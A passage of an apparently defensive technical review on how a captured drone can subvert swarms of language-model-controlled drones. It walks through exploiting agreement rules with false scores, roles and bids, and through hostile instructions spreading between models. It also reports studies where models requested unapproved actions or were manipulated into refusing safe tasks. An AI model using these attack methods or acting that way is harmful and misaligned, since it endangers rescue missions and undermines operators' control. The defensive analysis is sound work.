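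The experiments also left out unreliable radio links. Berdoz and colleagues delivered every message and didn't let liars block messages or send different ones to different agents. Anand and Pappas assumed reliable links with negligible delay, and Jo and Park assumed a known maximum delay. Radio links over a real hillside could violate all of these assumptions.

Lost messages can leave a filter with no values to pass on. To tolerate three liars, the filter in the height example would remove three values from each end of the list. If a drone receives only seven of the ten heights, one remains after filtering, and if it receives six, none do. Drones that lose different messages also have different lists, so their models no longer get the same numbers.

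Lost votes make stalls more likely. Under a two-thirds rule, ten drones need seven votes to stop. If an adversary has captured three drones and they don't vote, each of the seven honest drones must receive votes from all six of the others. If each vote has a 95 per cent chance of arriving, a given drone receives all six only 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶). The drones could resend their votes, but only until the deadline.

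## When the agreement rule spreads the instruction

Some agreement rules give certain drones more influence. A drone in radio contact with many teammates might set the plan for the rest, or the drone that bids highest might get the job. Such rules help an honest swarm agree quickly, but they rely on a number or label that each drone reports about itself. A captured drone can report whatever gives it the most influence, and honest drones that follow the rule will then spread its choice.

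LLM-Flock, RALLY and the consensus-based bundle algorithm all work like this. None comes with a test against a captured drone, so the attacks on them described here are inferred from the published rules. Nobody appears to have measured how often these attacks would work.

### Adopting the best-connected robot's plan

Robots that each run their own language model are bad at arranging themselves, a problem LLM-Flock addresses. Li, Menon and colleagues (2024) tested five simulated agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Challenges Faced by Large Language Models in Solving Multi-Agent Flocking*. They told the agents to form a circle while keeping a set distance apart, but in nearly 60 per cent of the tests, the agents gathered at a single point instead.

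Two of the same researchers then added an agreement rule. In the system that Li and Zhou (2025), in *LLM-Flock*, describe, each robot's model starts by proposing a position for every robot in the team. The robots then have to settle on one of these plans. Each robot i calculates an influence score:

I_i = |N_i| / N

|N_i| is the number of other robots within robot i's communication range, and N is the size of the team. Each robot broadcasts its plan and its score. It adopts the plan of its highest-scoring neighbour if that neighbour's score is higher than its own and the plans differ. The rule favours plans from well-connected robots because these should reach the others sooner. Ordinary code then assigns the robot the nearest free position in the new plan, and the robot's model chooses the next step towards that position.

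The rule worked well among honest robots. Li and Zhou tested it with five language models and teams of three to ten simulated robots, which formed triangles, squares and circles. Without the rule, the robots ended up scattered or bunched together. Li and Zhou also used GPT-5 to fly three to five Crazyflies, small indoor drones, in a proof of concept that left out the model's response time, which can exceed 10 seconds per step.

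A robot could easily misreport its connectivity, because it counts its own neighbours and the paper describes no check on the count. Suppose the ten search drones use this rule and the captured drone 4 has three neighbours, so its true score is 0.3. If it broadcasts 0.8, it outranks every drone with seven neighbours or fewer. A drone that receives the score can't easily disprove it, because some of the claimed neighbours could be outside the receiver's radio range.

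The false plan could also travel further than the false score. Suppose drone 7 has five neighbours and drone 2, which can't hear drone 4, has three:

1. Drone 4 broadcasts a false plan with a score of 0.8. Drone 7 adopts the plan because its own score is only 0.5.
2. Drone 7 broadcasts the plan as its own current plan, with its honest score of 0.5.
3. Drone 2 has a score of 0.3, so it adopts the plan from drone 7, provided that drone 7 is its best-connected neighbour.

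If drone 4 had reported its true score, drone 7 would have ignored it. Drone 2 has no reason to be suspicious, because drone 7 is honest and reports its true score.

The rule is also fragile when all ten drones can hear each other. Each drone then has a score of 0.9, since it doesn't count itself, and under the published rule a drone adopts another's plan only if the other's score is strictly higher. Honest drones would therefore never adopt each other's plans, and would follow only a captured drone that claimed a score such as 0.95. Code could reject any score above 0.9 as impossible. In a sparser network, the swarm could require a signed confirmation from each claimed neighbour, but drone 4 could still fly to the middle of the swarm and get a high score without lying about its neighbours.

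The harm drone 4 could do with this influence depends on the message format. A plan is a list of coordinates, and the receiving robot's software copies the adopted plan into its model's next prompt. If the software accepts only ten pairs of numbers, drone 4 could send the swarm to the wrong valley but couldn't spread a malicious sentence. The models in LLM-Flock also write out their reasoning, but the paper describes broadcasting only the plan and the score. If a developer broadcast the reasoning too, a self-propagating instruction could spread through the swarm, and the influence rule would favour text from whichever drone claimed the most neighbours.

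LLM-Flock has a second self-reported priority, called urgency, which is a robot's distance from its goal. When two robots are about to collide, the less urgent one has to give way. Ordinary code checks the planned paths and prompts that robot's model for another step up to three times. If none of these avoids the collision, the robot stays where it is. In ten trials with ten simulated robots, each of three models had collisions in four to six trials without this check and in none with it. But a captured drone that reported a very distant goal would have right of way over almost every other drone, and might be able to hold honest drones in place by repeatedly planning to cross their paths.

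### Deferring to a commander

In *RALLY*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave simulated drones the harder job of covering target areas in groups of at least three while a pursuer chased the nearest group. Each drone's language model first chooses a target based on the drone's own observations, and this choice is the drone's intention. A small trained network then gives the drone one of three roles. A Commander keeps its own choice, a Coordinator takes the Commander's choice into account, and an Executor follows the Coordinator's.

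The drone then hears from its neighbours, and its model makes a final choice using this information:

z_i = (o_i, {(p_j, v_j, g′_j, k_j) for each neighbour j})

The term o_i stands for drone i's own observations. For each neighbour j, p_j is its position, v_j its velocity, g′_j its intended target and k_j its role. Wang and colleagues describe this as communication in structured natural language, but the only words in the list are the names of the roles. The receiving drone's software inserts the values into a fixed template, and the model must choose one of eight points. This is a much narrower channel than the free text in *LLM2Swarm*.

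RALLY earned a higher average reward than three other systems over 30 test episodes, and its results varied the least. With only Commanders and Executors, the average was slightly better than with Executors alone, but the results varied far more, which Wang and colleagues attribute to over-reliance on the Commander. Deferring to one drone was therefore risky even when every drone was honest. Adding Coordinators raised the average and reduced the variation.

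A captured drone could identify itself as a Commander and report the wrong target. The paper describes no check that a neighbour's role came from the trained network, and Executors are instructed to follow. If an Executor's model gives an unusable answer, the software makes the drone follow any available Commander or Coordinator, so drones with unreliable models would be especially vulnerable.

It is hard to predict how often honest drones would go along with this. The paper gives four worked examples of a drone's final choice, but in each the neighbours already preferred the same target, so the examples don't show what an Executor's model does when a Commander's target looks wrong.

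A false target would probably spread less far than in LLM-Flock. Each drone sends the others the first intention it formed, before hearing theirs, and its model keeps no memory between decisions. An Executor that follows drone 4 to the wrong place therefore doesn't broadcast drone 4's target as its own intention in the same round. The false target could still spread further if drones relayed it, and Wang and colleagues mention communication through intermediate drones. Teammates might also follow the Executor to its new position, since they need to form groups.

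### Awarding the task to the highest bid

The consensus-based bundle algorithm is older and uses no language model. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, designed it so that a fleet of vehicles could share out tasks without an auctioneer. Each vehicle builds an ordered list of the tasks it wants, called a bundle, and bids on them. It then exchanges bids with its neighbours, and every vehicle keeps the highest bid it has seen for each task:

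b_i(t + 1) = the largest b_j(t) among vehicle i and its neighbours

The highest bid spreads one hop per round until every vehicle has it. Choi and colleagues prove that, under reasonable assumptions about how vehicles score tasks, the fleet always ends with an assignment in which no two vehicles have the same task. They also prove a limit on how much worse this assignment can be than the best possible one. The assignment stays conflict-free even if the vehicles have inconsistent information about their surroundings. The approach is still in use. Robots in the benchmark *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) forward winning bids they learned from other robots.

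Suppose the search drones calculate each bid as 100 minus the number of seconds they need to reach the cell. For cell 37, drone 7 honestly bids 60 and drone 2 bids 45. Drone 4 is 90 seconds away and should bid 10, but it bids 99. Every honest drone that receives this bid replaces the lower one in its records and forwards the 99. One false bid is enough, however many honest drones there are. The mathematical guarantee still holds, because the whole swarm agrees that exactly one drone will search cell 37, but drone 4 never searches it.

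The damage could extend beyond one cell. In the bundle version of the auction, a drone that loses a task also gives up every later task in its bundle, because their value depended on the planned route. If drone 7 was due to search cells 37, 38 and 39 in that order and lost cell 37, it would have to bid again for the other two.

A resilient filter would discard the 99 as an extreme value, but in an auction the extreme value is usually the useful one. If the drones ignored the highest bid in an honest auction, cell 37 would go to drone 2, which is 15 seconds further away than drone 7. Drone 4 could also get round the filter by waiting for drone 7's bid of 60 and then bidding 59. The filter would remove the 60 and drone 4 would win.

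Mirzaei and Esposito (2014), in *An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols*, examined what happens when agents bid again on tasks they have already lost. They used Alloy, a tool that searches a small model of a system for cases that break a stated property, and found cases in which the agents never reached agreement. A malicious agent could therefore block an allocation by bidding repeatedly. To detect this, Mirzaei and Esposito suggest that agents sign their bids and keep a history of their neighbours' bids. But these measures wouldn't expose drone 4's false first bid, which looks the same as an honest bid from a drone close to the cell.

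They also found that honest agents could loop forever if an agent's bid for one task can rise after it takes on another. A conventional program can prevent this by calculating bids with a suitable formula. A language model that made up its own bids might not follow the formula, so it is safer for ordinary code to calculate them.

Weaknesses like these seem to be common. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites earlier work that found a lack of authentication and no guarantees against Byzantine members in multi-robot task allocation. But a false bid is only a number, so it can't change the other drones' goals.

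### Votes that fail together

A majority vote seems safer because every drone has the same influence. But its protection depends on the drones making different mistakes.

Suppose the ten drones are voting on which of two valleys to search. Drone 4 votes for the wrong one, and its messages give each of the other nine a 0.2 chance of doing the same. A wrong majority of six needs at least five of those nine votes. If the drones' errors are independent, the chance of this is

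P(X ≥ 5) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(9 − k), for k from 5 to 9

where X is the number of misled drones and C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k drones out of nine. The answer is about 2.0 per cent. If the nine drones run identical models that all fail together, it is 20 per cent. In both cases, each drone has the same chance of being misled.

Partial correlation also makes the vote less reliable. If the drones react identically half the time and independently otherwise, the chance of a wrong majority is about 11 per cent. Correlation also reduces the benefit of a better model. If errors are independent, cutting each drone's chance of being misled from 20 to 5 per cent lowers the chance of a wrong majority about 600-fold, to 0.003 per cent. If the drones all fail together, the same improvement lowers it only fourfold, to 5 per cent.

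If errors are independent, there is a 6.6 per cent chance that exactly four of the other nine drones will be misled, which would split the vote 5–5. A rule that broke ties in drone 4's favour would therefore raise the drone's chance of success from 2.0 to 8.6 per cent.

Using a different model on each drone would help only if the models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, checked this with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

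| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also tended to share errors, even across companies and architectures. A designer who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

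These percentages can't be used directly in the ten-drone calculation, because they leave out cases where only one of the two models was wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes them, dividing the number of times both models give the same wrong answer by the number of times at least one is wrong. For two drones in the valley vote, the ratio would be 0.04/0.36, or 11 per cent, if their errors were independent, and 100 per cent if they always failed together. A designer could measure the ratio on hostile messages before deciding which models to combine.

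When models make the same errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

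The models' confidence may not reveal that an answer they agree on is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult questions. All four models got six of them wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. The study was exploratory, its sample was small, and some of the comparisons were not statistically significant.

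All these results come from text-only models answering ordinary questions with no attacker, so they don't show how often the same hostile message would work on different models. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that instructions developed against one model often worked on another, which suggests that this could be common. An adversary would look for messages that work on several models.

### Voting before or after discussion

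The drones could vote as soon as each has formed its own view, or discuss the question first. In RALLY, each drone forms an intention and then revises it, so a vote could come before or after the revision. Wang and colleagues prove that the revised choice earns a higher expected reward, but their proof assumes that the additional context improves the drone's decisions. If that context includes a report from a captured drone, it could make them worse.

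In experiments with text-only agents, Lee and colleagues found that exchanging answers made some weaker agents more accurate, but Ju and colleagues found that a single agent trained to lie led most debates to a wrong answer.

Part of the danger is conformity, the tendency to change an answer to match the group's. In Solomon Asch's experiments, published in 1951, people conformed on about 32 per cent of the trials in which everyone else gave the same wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) recreates this situation by showing a language model seven identical wrong answers before it gives its own. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced a benchmark for conformity in groups of models. According to *CONCAT* (2026), a proposal for forming teams of agents, earlier studies found that repeated wrong answers can make a model abandon a correct one, though models that were confident at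 first tended to resist and larger models conformed less. *CONCAT* also notes that most of these studies used unanimous or carefully controlled groups, so they provide little evidence about the mixture of views that a drone would normally receive.

A single captured drone can't create a unanimous majority. It could come closer if the drones voted one at a time and each saw the earlier votes. Drone 4 could vote first, and any drone that copied its vote would add to the pressure on the next. Simultaneous voting would prevent this.

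Whether discussion is worth the risk depends on how good the drones' separate judgements are. Suppose drone 4 always votes for the wrong valley, and each honest drone has a 10 per cent chance of choosing it when deciding alone. Discussion cuts that chance to 5 per cent, but it also lets drone 4 send a message that has a chance x of misleading all nine at once.

| Honest drones' ordinary errors | Wrong majority, vote before discussion | Wrong majority, vote after discussion if x = 0 | Discussion helps only if x is below |
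|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.09% | 0.003% | 0.09% |
| All the same | 10% | 5% | 5.3% |

If the drones' errors are independent, the early vote is already so reliable that discussion is worthwhile only if drone 4's message fails more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If the drones all make the same mistakes, discussion could improve more on the early vote, so the swarm can accept more risk. This assumes that discussion can correct a shared mistake, which is doubtful if all the drones run the same model and have seen the same things.

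Discussion is most valuable when one drone has information the others don't. If only drone 2 has photographed a red jacket in the west valley, the other drones have no reason to vote for that valley until drone 2 reports it. An early vote would probably send the swarm the wrong way even without an adversary. Instead of discussing freely, the drones could share facts in fixed fields, such as the type of object, its coordinates and a picture, and then vote without reading each other's arguments. Drone 4 could still falsely report a jacket, and its picture could contain hostile text, but it would have fewer ways to influence the other models.

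The swarm could also vote twice. Each drone would sign and send one vote before the discussion and another after it, and ordinary code would compare the results. If seven drones changed their votes after a message from drone 4, the swarm could hold position until another drone had checked the claim. The code couldn't treat the change as proof of an attack, because drone 2's genuine photograph might change just as many votes. The comparison is also useful only if the models hadn't read hostile text in drone 4's earlier reports before the first vote.

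A second vote takes time. The model that RALLY used for its most realistic simulations took about 14 seconds on average to answer on a desktop graphics card, and it would probably be slower on a drone's onboard computer.

The table compares the agreement rules. Experiments with text-only agents support its entry on what voting after discussion amplifies. Its entries on what the other rules amplify are based on analysis alone.

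| Rule | What it resists | What it amplifies | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the best-connected neighbour's plan (LLM-Flock) | Conflicting plans from honest robots | A false plan from a drone that overstates its connections | Honest drones adopt the plan and broadcast it with their own scores |
| Defer to a Commander (RALLY) | Scattered choices of target | A false target from a drone that calls itself a Commander | Executors have instructions to follow, though they don't rebroadcast the target as their own intention |
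| Award the task to the highest bid (bundle algorithm) | Two drones taking the same task | A false high bid | One extreme value beats any number of honest bids, and every drone forwards it |
| Majority vote before discussion | A captured drone's arguments, and its single vote | Mistakes that the drones' models share | Each drone has one vote, but identical models may all cast it the same way |
| Majority vote after discussion | Mistakes that a teammate's evidence can correct | A persuasive lie or a malicious instruction | Every model reads the captured drone's text before voting |
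| Average after a resilient filter | Extreme false numbers from up to f drones | False numbers from more than f drones | The filter removes only f values from each end, so the rest pull the honest drones towards them |

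## Checks that do not depend on a vote

An agreement rule combines what the drones propose, so an adversary can defeat it by misleading enough of them. A swarm can also check a message or an action against something the drones' proposals can't change, such as a list of permissions or a physical measurement.

Suppose the captured drone 4 sends a report with three parts. It claims to have seen a red jacket in cell 91, which is open ground. It adds, in the operator's style, that the search has moved and that drone 7 should cross the northern boundary into the next valley. It ends by telling every reader to repeat the message. Four checks could limit the damage:

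| Check | What it reads | What it decides | Main cost | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority rules | The proposed action, the mission's permissions and any signed order | Whether the drone may take the action | Blocked legitimate work | A harmful action that the rules permit |
| Provenance records | Signed messages and a log of what each model read | Which inputs could have led to an action | Storage, radio traffic and time to investigate | Harm done before anyone reads the log |
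| Sensor comparison | A claim and a separate measurement | Whether the measurement supports the claim, contradicts it or neither | Flight time | A claim about a place that no other sensor can see |
| Conventional limits | The planned path and the other drones' positions | Whether the path is physically safe | Detours, computing time and rejected plans | A safe flight to the wrong place |

### Authority rules outside the model

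In the search, a teammate may report an observation, but only the operator may change the mission. Ordinary code on each drone can enforce this rule. The code stores the search area and a list of permitted actions, and checks every action the language model proposes. If an action would change the mission, the code rejects it unless it finds a matching order signed by the ground station.

Even if drone 4's report completely deceived drone 7's model and the model proposed crossing the boundary, drone 7 would stay in the search area. Capturing more drones wouldn't help the adversary forge the order, as long as the ground station signs with its own key. The rule doesn't stop drone 7 from repeating the hostile sentence, though, so the code would also have to restrict what the model can send.

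Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, describe such rules mathematically. An approval is valid if it covers this exact action, is recent, and carries signatures from everyone in at least one approved group. The number of signers an adversary must compromise to approve a false claim is the size of the smallest approved group:

κ = min |Q|, over all approved groups Q

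κ is 1 if the ground station can approve a change alone, and 2 if any two of three commanders must sign. Drones belong to none of these groups, so their signatures don't count.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with text-only agents that handled requests such as expense claims. When the approval was invalid, Llama 4 Maverick still requested the protected action in 54.2 per cent of trials and Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The code carried out none of the agents' invalid requests, which was certain if it checked every request. In a separate test, a false claim passed the check when enough compromised signers had approved it.

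A captured drone has valid keys. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker with the same advantage in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. In their chain of four text-only agents, one agent reviewed each task and another carried it out on a database. The attacker controlled the reviewer and its signing key. Without checks, every unsafe task went ahead. Checking signatures alone made no difference, because the forged approvals had valid signatures. Comparing each action with a separate list of permissions stopped all the unsafe tasks, even though the reviewer remained compromised.

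The main version of that list used the same labels as the scoring, so it was certain to be right. A hand-written list gave the same result, but it came from the same team and agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. Writing a correct list for a real search would be harder, because the operator can't foresee everything the drones might need to do.

### What the rules cost

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends that once an agent has read untrusted input, the input should be unable to trigger any consequential action. Drones on a search can't follow this principle strictly, because a sighting reported by one drone should send another drone to look.

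CaMeL, a defence for software agents, comes close to it. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, while a second reads untrusted data but can't use tools. Ordinary code tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against the rules before allowing it. In the search, the first model might plan to send the nearest free drone to any reported sighting, and the second would convert drone 4's report into an object and a cell number. Drone 4's order would have no effect, but its false sighting would still send a drone to cell 91.

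The table shows how several systems affected both attacks and legitimate work. All the results come from text-only software agents, and the tests differed too much to rank the systems.

| System | Successful attacks, before and after | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Permission list, Safin and colleagues, captured reviewer | 100% → 0% | No safe tasks blocked |
| Separate planner, gate, executor and auditor, Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* | 98.3% → 7.7% | 11.1% of legitimate actions wrongly denied |
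| Progent, tested in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* | 25.8% → 4.2% | Tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1% |
| CaMeL, its developers' figures | None succeeded with CaMeL | Tasks completed fell from 84% without it to 77% |
| Review of combined information, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling* | 86.0% → 0% | 95.6% of authorized uses completed either way |

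Progent checks each action against rules that a language model writes and updates. In one test, a small open model needed about 15 times as many model calls per task with Progent as without it. An attack designed to make Progent loosen its rules succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time, but the testers wrote only one such attack, by hand. They also work for a company that sells agent security, and their results have not been peer-reviewed.

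A hostile message can also make a model refuse legitimate work. In a second attack, Safin and colleagues planted a forged approval in a document. This made the reviewer more cautious, and it blocked 49 per cent of the safe tasks even with the permission list in place. Removing forged approvals from the text before the reviewer saw it cut this to 7 per cent. Drone 7 might similarly start to reject genuine orders after reading drone 4's fake one, and a permission list can't make it carry them out.

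It helps if the code offers an alternative when it blocks an action. In one set of tests, *APPA* (2026), a system that helps agents recover from blocked actions, completed 69 to 77 per cent of tasks without a successful attack. A system that only tracked the origin of data and blocked forbidden actions completed 36 to 45 per cent, although APPA's developers built that comparison system themselves. When drone 7's code rejects the flight across the boundary, it could send the model a list of the cells that still need searching.

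### Provenance records

A provenance record links an action to the messages that could have caused it. Each drone gives every message a number, and each time its language model runs, ordinary code logs which messages were in the context and what the model produced. Also listing in each report the last 20 messages read by the drone that wrote it would add 160 bytes, at 8 bytes per message number.

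Suppose drone 7 repeats drone 4's order in its own words, and drone 2, which has no authority rules, flies into the next valley. An operator who looked only at the flight path would blame drone 2. With the log, the operator could see that drone 2 had read a report from drone 7, and that drone 7 had read drone 4's report before writing its own. A log like this would also have helped in the kitchen experiments, where Bob broke things because of a notice in Alice's observations.

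But drone 2 also read reports from eight other drones, which had read reports from each other, so tracing every link back two steps could implicate the whole swarm. If the drones share a planner, tracing back even one step implicates all ten.

The operator could narrow this down by rerunning the planner without each report in turn and seeing when the bad order disappears. That takes at least ten model calls, and more if the model's output varies. It can also fail if two reports contain the instruction, since removing either one leaves the other. *AttnTrace* (2025) presents a method for identifying which passages in a model's context induced a harmful action. Its tests included a healthcare agent with three malicious texts planted in its memory.

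Paraphrasing makes the source harder to trace. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that conventional tracking follows data through a program's memory, but a language model can rewrite hostile text or let it influence a later decision without copying any of it. The auditing tool it proposes for such cases works after the event, so it couldn't stop drone 2 from leaving. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) hides a statistical signal in each agent's writing so an auditor can identify the author without logs. But if drone 7 had paraphrased the order, the signal would identify drone 7 rather than the original author.

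Keeping a claim's provenance attached to it can also prevent mistakes. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a format that keeps a claim's source, evidence and history separate from its content. Text-only agents using it made fewer unsupported changes to claims as they passed them on. In a drone swarm using this format, drone 7 would report that drone 4 claims to have seen a jacket, instead of reporting that there is a jacket. The format doesn't check whether a claim is true or stop agents from passing it on.

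Relying on the language model to interpret these labels is risky. When Zhu and colleagues added an authenticated statement that the sender had authority, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the requested action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the claim was false. The increase was similar when the claim was true, so the label made the model more likely to comply without helping it distinguish true claims from false ones. It is better for ordinary code and the operator to use the provenance information.

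Records can also reveal a harmful plan whose parts each look harmless. The planner in the surveillance mission described earlier, for example, split a prohibited task into permitted parts. Zhang and colleagues studied a similar problem with protected information split among text-only agents. Checking each piece separately let through 413 of 480 forbidden uses, while checking the pieces together let through none. However, when they spread the pieces among as many agents as possible, the system failed to connect them in 19 of 168 runs, even though no information was missing.

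A captured drone can falsify its own log. Drone 4 could claim that it was repeating an order from drone 2, but it couldn't produce drone 2's signature on that order. It could also claim to have read the order on a sign, and the log alone couldn't show whether drone 4 was captured or deceived. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists no benchmark that tests the whole chain of records, and the descriptions it reviewed don't establish that tampering with the records would be detected.

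### Comparing a claim with another sensor

Drone 2 can see cell 91 from where it is flying. Its camera shows bare grass where drone 4 reported a jacket, so the swarm can mark the claim as disputed and keep drone 7 where it is. One drone's photograph can outweigh any number of reports that repeat drone 4's claim, because the drones sending them have no evidence of their own.

A disagreement doesn't show which drone is wrong. Drone 2 might be the captured one, or the jacket might have blown away. A third camera could help, just as readings from several other robots exposed the faulty one in *LLM2Swarm*'s showcase.

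It is harder to check a report that drone 4 searched a cell and found nothing, because an empty cell looks the same whether or not drone 4 went there. The swarm could require a photograph of every finished cell and have other drones photograph a random share of the cells again. If drone 4 fakes m photographs and the others recheck a share q, the chance of checking at least one fake is about

1 − (1 − q)^m

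Rechecking 10 per cent of the cells would catch a drone that faked ten photographs about 65 per cent of the time, provided every fake differs visibly from the new picture. If drone 4 faked only the photograph of the cell where the walker is lying, the chance of catching it would be 10 per cent. Rechecking every cell would roughly double the work of the search.

The second sensor also has to be independent of the attack. If the jacket is next to a hostile sign, drone 2's language model might read the sign and be deceived too. An image detector that outputs only an object type and a probability would be safer than a model that can follow written instructions. A fixed ground camera wouldn't necessarily help, since the threat analysis by Nagaraja and colleagues includes an attacker who supplies false pictures through an external camera.

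Zhu and colleagues suggest combining independent checks of the facts with signatures and permissions, but they didn't test the combination.

### Flight limits and SwarmGPT

Conventional software can keep a drone's flight physically safe whatever the language model proposes. One example is SwarmGPT, which choreographs drone displays to music and has been flown on real drones (Schuck, Dahanaggamaarachchi and colleagues, 2024, *SwarmGPT*).

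GPT-4 receives the beat times and other features of a song and designs a performance. It either writes coordinates for every drone or chooses from 12 ready-made movements, such as a spiral or a wave. A safety filter then calculates a smooth path for each drone that follows the design while obeying four limits:

- The drone's position, p, stays inside the flying area.
- Its speed stays within the maximum: ‖v‖ ≤ v_max.
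- The motors can produce the thrust: f_min ≤ ‖a + g‖ ≤ f_max, where a is the drone's acceleration and g is the upward acceleration needed to cancel gravity.
- The drone stays outside an oval envelope around each of its neighbours: (Δx/r_x)² + (Δy/r_y)² + (Δz/r_z)² ≥ 1, where Δx, Δy and Δz are the distances between the two drones in each direction, and r_x, r_y and r_z set the size of the envelope.

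The envelope prevents collisions and keeps drones out of the air that others push down. The filter predicts a short stretch of flight, uses the first step, and recalculates eight times a second.

Schuck and colleagues simulated up to 200 drones and flew up to 20 small ones indoors. The filter prevented collisions that the language model's designs would have caused. The filter's average calculation time per drone rose from 2.9 milliseconds with 10 drones to 23.1 milliseconds with 200. In 15 performances with 20 drones, the filter moved the paths by an average of 8.5 centimetres when the model used ready-made movements and 23 centimetres when the model wrote coordinates.

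Limiting the model's choices also made its plans more reliable. When GPT-4 wrote coordinates, about half of its designs for 10 drones were usable, and none of its designs for the largest swarms were. When it used ready-made movements and had up to two chances to correct errors, between 85 and 100 per cent of its designs were usable. The developers acknowledge that using ready-made movements restricts what the model can design.

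None of the tests included an attacker. The real flights took place under favourable conditions, with a motion-capture system measuring the drones' positions and a central computer calculating their paths before take-off. The filter can fail to find a solution if a plan is too far from feasible, so a drone in the search would need a default action, such as holding its position.

In the search, a similar filter would stop drone 7 at the northern boundary and steer it around drone 2. The filter couldn't control drone 4, because the adversary could remove the software. If the drones relied on each other's broadcasts instead of motion capture, drone 4 could also force drone 7 to turn aside by reporting a false position in its path.

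### A permitted diversion that nobody can check

Suppose drone 4 leaves out the order and reports only the jacket, this time at the bottom of a ravine. The ravine is inside the search area, but no other drone can see into it. Drone 7 was about to search cell 37, where the walker is lying.

The authority rules let drone 7 investigate a sighting. The provenance record correctly identifies drone 4 as the source, but there is no reason yet to distrust drone 4. No other sensor can see the ravine. The flight software finds a safe path inside the boundary, so drone 7 leaves cell 37 unsearched and flies to the ravine. All four checks have worked as designed, but the adversary has still caused a harmful diversion. *Adaptive Evaluation* describes such attacks, which use only authorized actions, as an open threat to software agents too, but its experiments didn't test one.

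The swarm can't safely ignore the report, because the jacket might be real. But it can limit how much flight time one unconfirmed claim can use. If drone 7 needs 90 seconds to reach the ravine, 60 to look around and 90 to return, the diversion takes four minutes, or 16 per cent of a 25-minute battery. Without a limit, drone 4 could make a new claim every four minutes and keep one teammate busy for the whole search.

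A simple limit would be to send only one drone to check a claim from drone 4, and to send none to check another until somebody has confirmed the first. Drone 4 could then waste only four minutes, and an adversary with three captured drones could waste twelve. But an honest drone that mistook a red rock for a jacket would find it harder to get help if it later saw the walker. The limit also wouldn't protect drone 7 if the ravine were dangerous, for example because the adversary was waiting there to capture it.

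### Asking the operator

An operator could decide whether the ravine is worth a visit, perhaps because they know which path the walker took. The operator should see drone 4's original message and picture and the provenance record, since a language model's summary might repeat the false claim more persuasively.

Too many requests would make this check useless. If each of the ten drones asked for a decision every two minutes, the operator would get a request every 12 seconds. Ameri and colleagues warn that a voice-command system with almost no catastrophic failures could still be unusable if it constantly asked for confirmation. *Adaptive Evaluation* adds that people tire of approving requests and an attacker can target their judgement. The swarm should therefore ask only about decisions that are hard to reverse or take a drone away from important work.

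On a slow link, the situation may change before the answer arrives. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 400 metres during a 40-second delay. While it waits, drone 7 should usually keep searching cell 37 rather than hover or set off for the ravine. The approval should expire and apply to one specific action. In Jing's system, each approval works only once and only for the exact command that the operator or policy approved. Drone 7's approval might cover one flight to cell 91 within the next two minutes, so that drone 4 couldn't reuse it to justify another trip.

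Jamming the radio link stops the drones from receiving answers to their requests for approval. If they treated silence as approval, the adversary in the van could get any request approved by jamming the link. If they treated it as refusal, jamming would stop them from investigating a genuine sighting that needed approval. If they returned to base whenever the link failed, the adversary could use jamming to end the search.

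The operator can reduce this problem by signing limited permissions before take-off. For example, each drone might be allowed to investigate one sighting inside the search area without asking, but never to cross the boundary. The drones could then keep searching during jamming, but drone 4 could use the same permission to send drone 7 to the ravine. The longer the swarm has to work without a link, the more the operator must authorize in advance, and the greater the number of harmful diversions the rules will allow.
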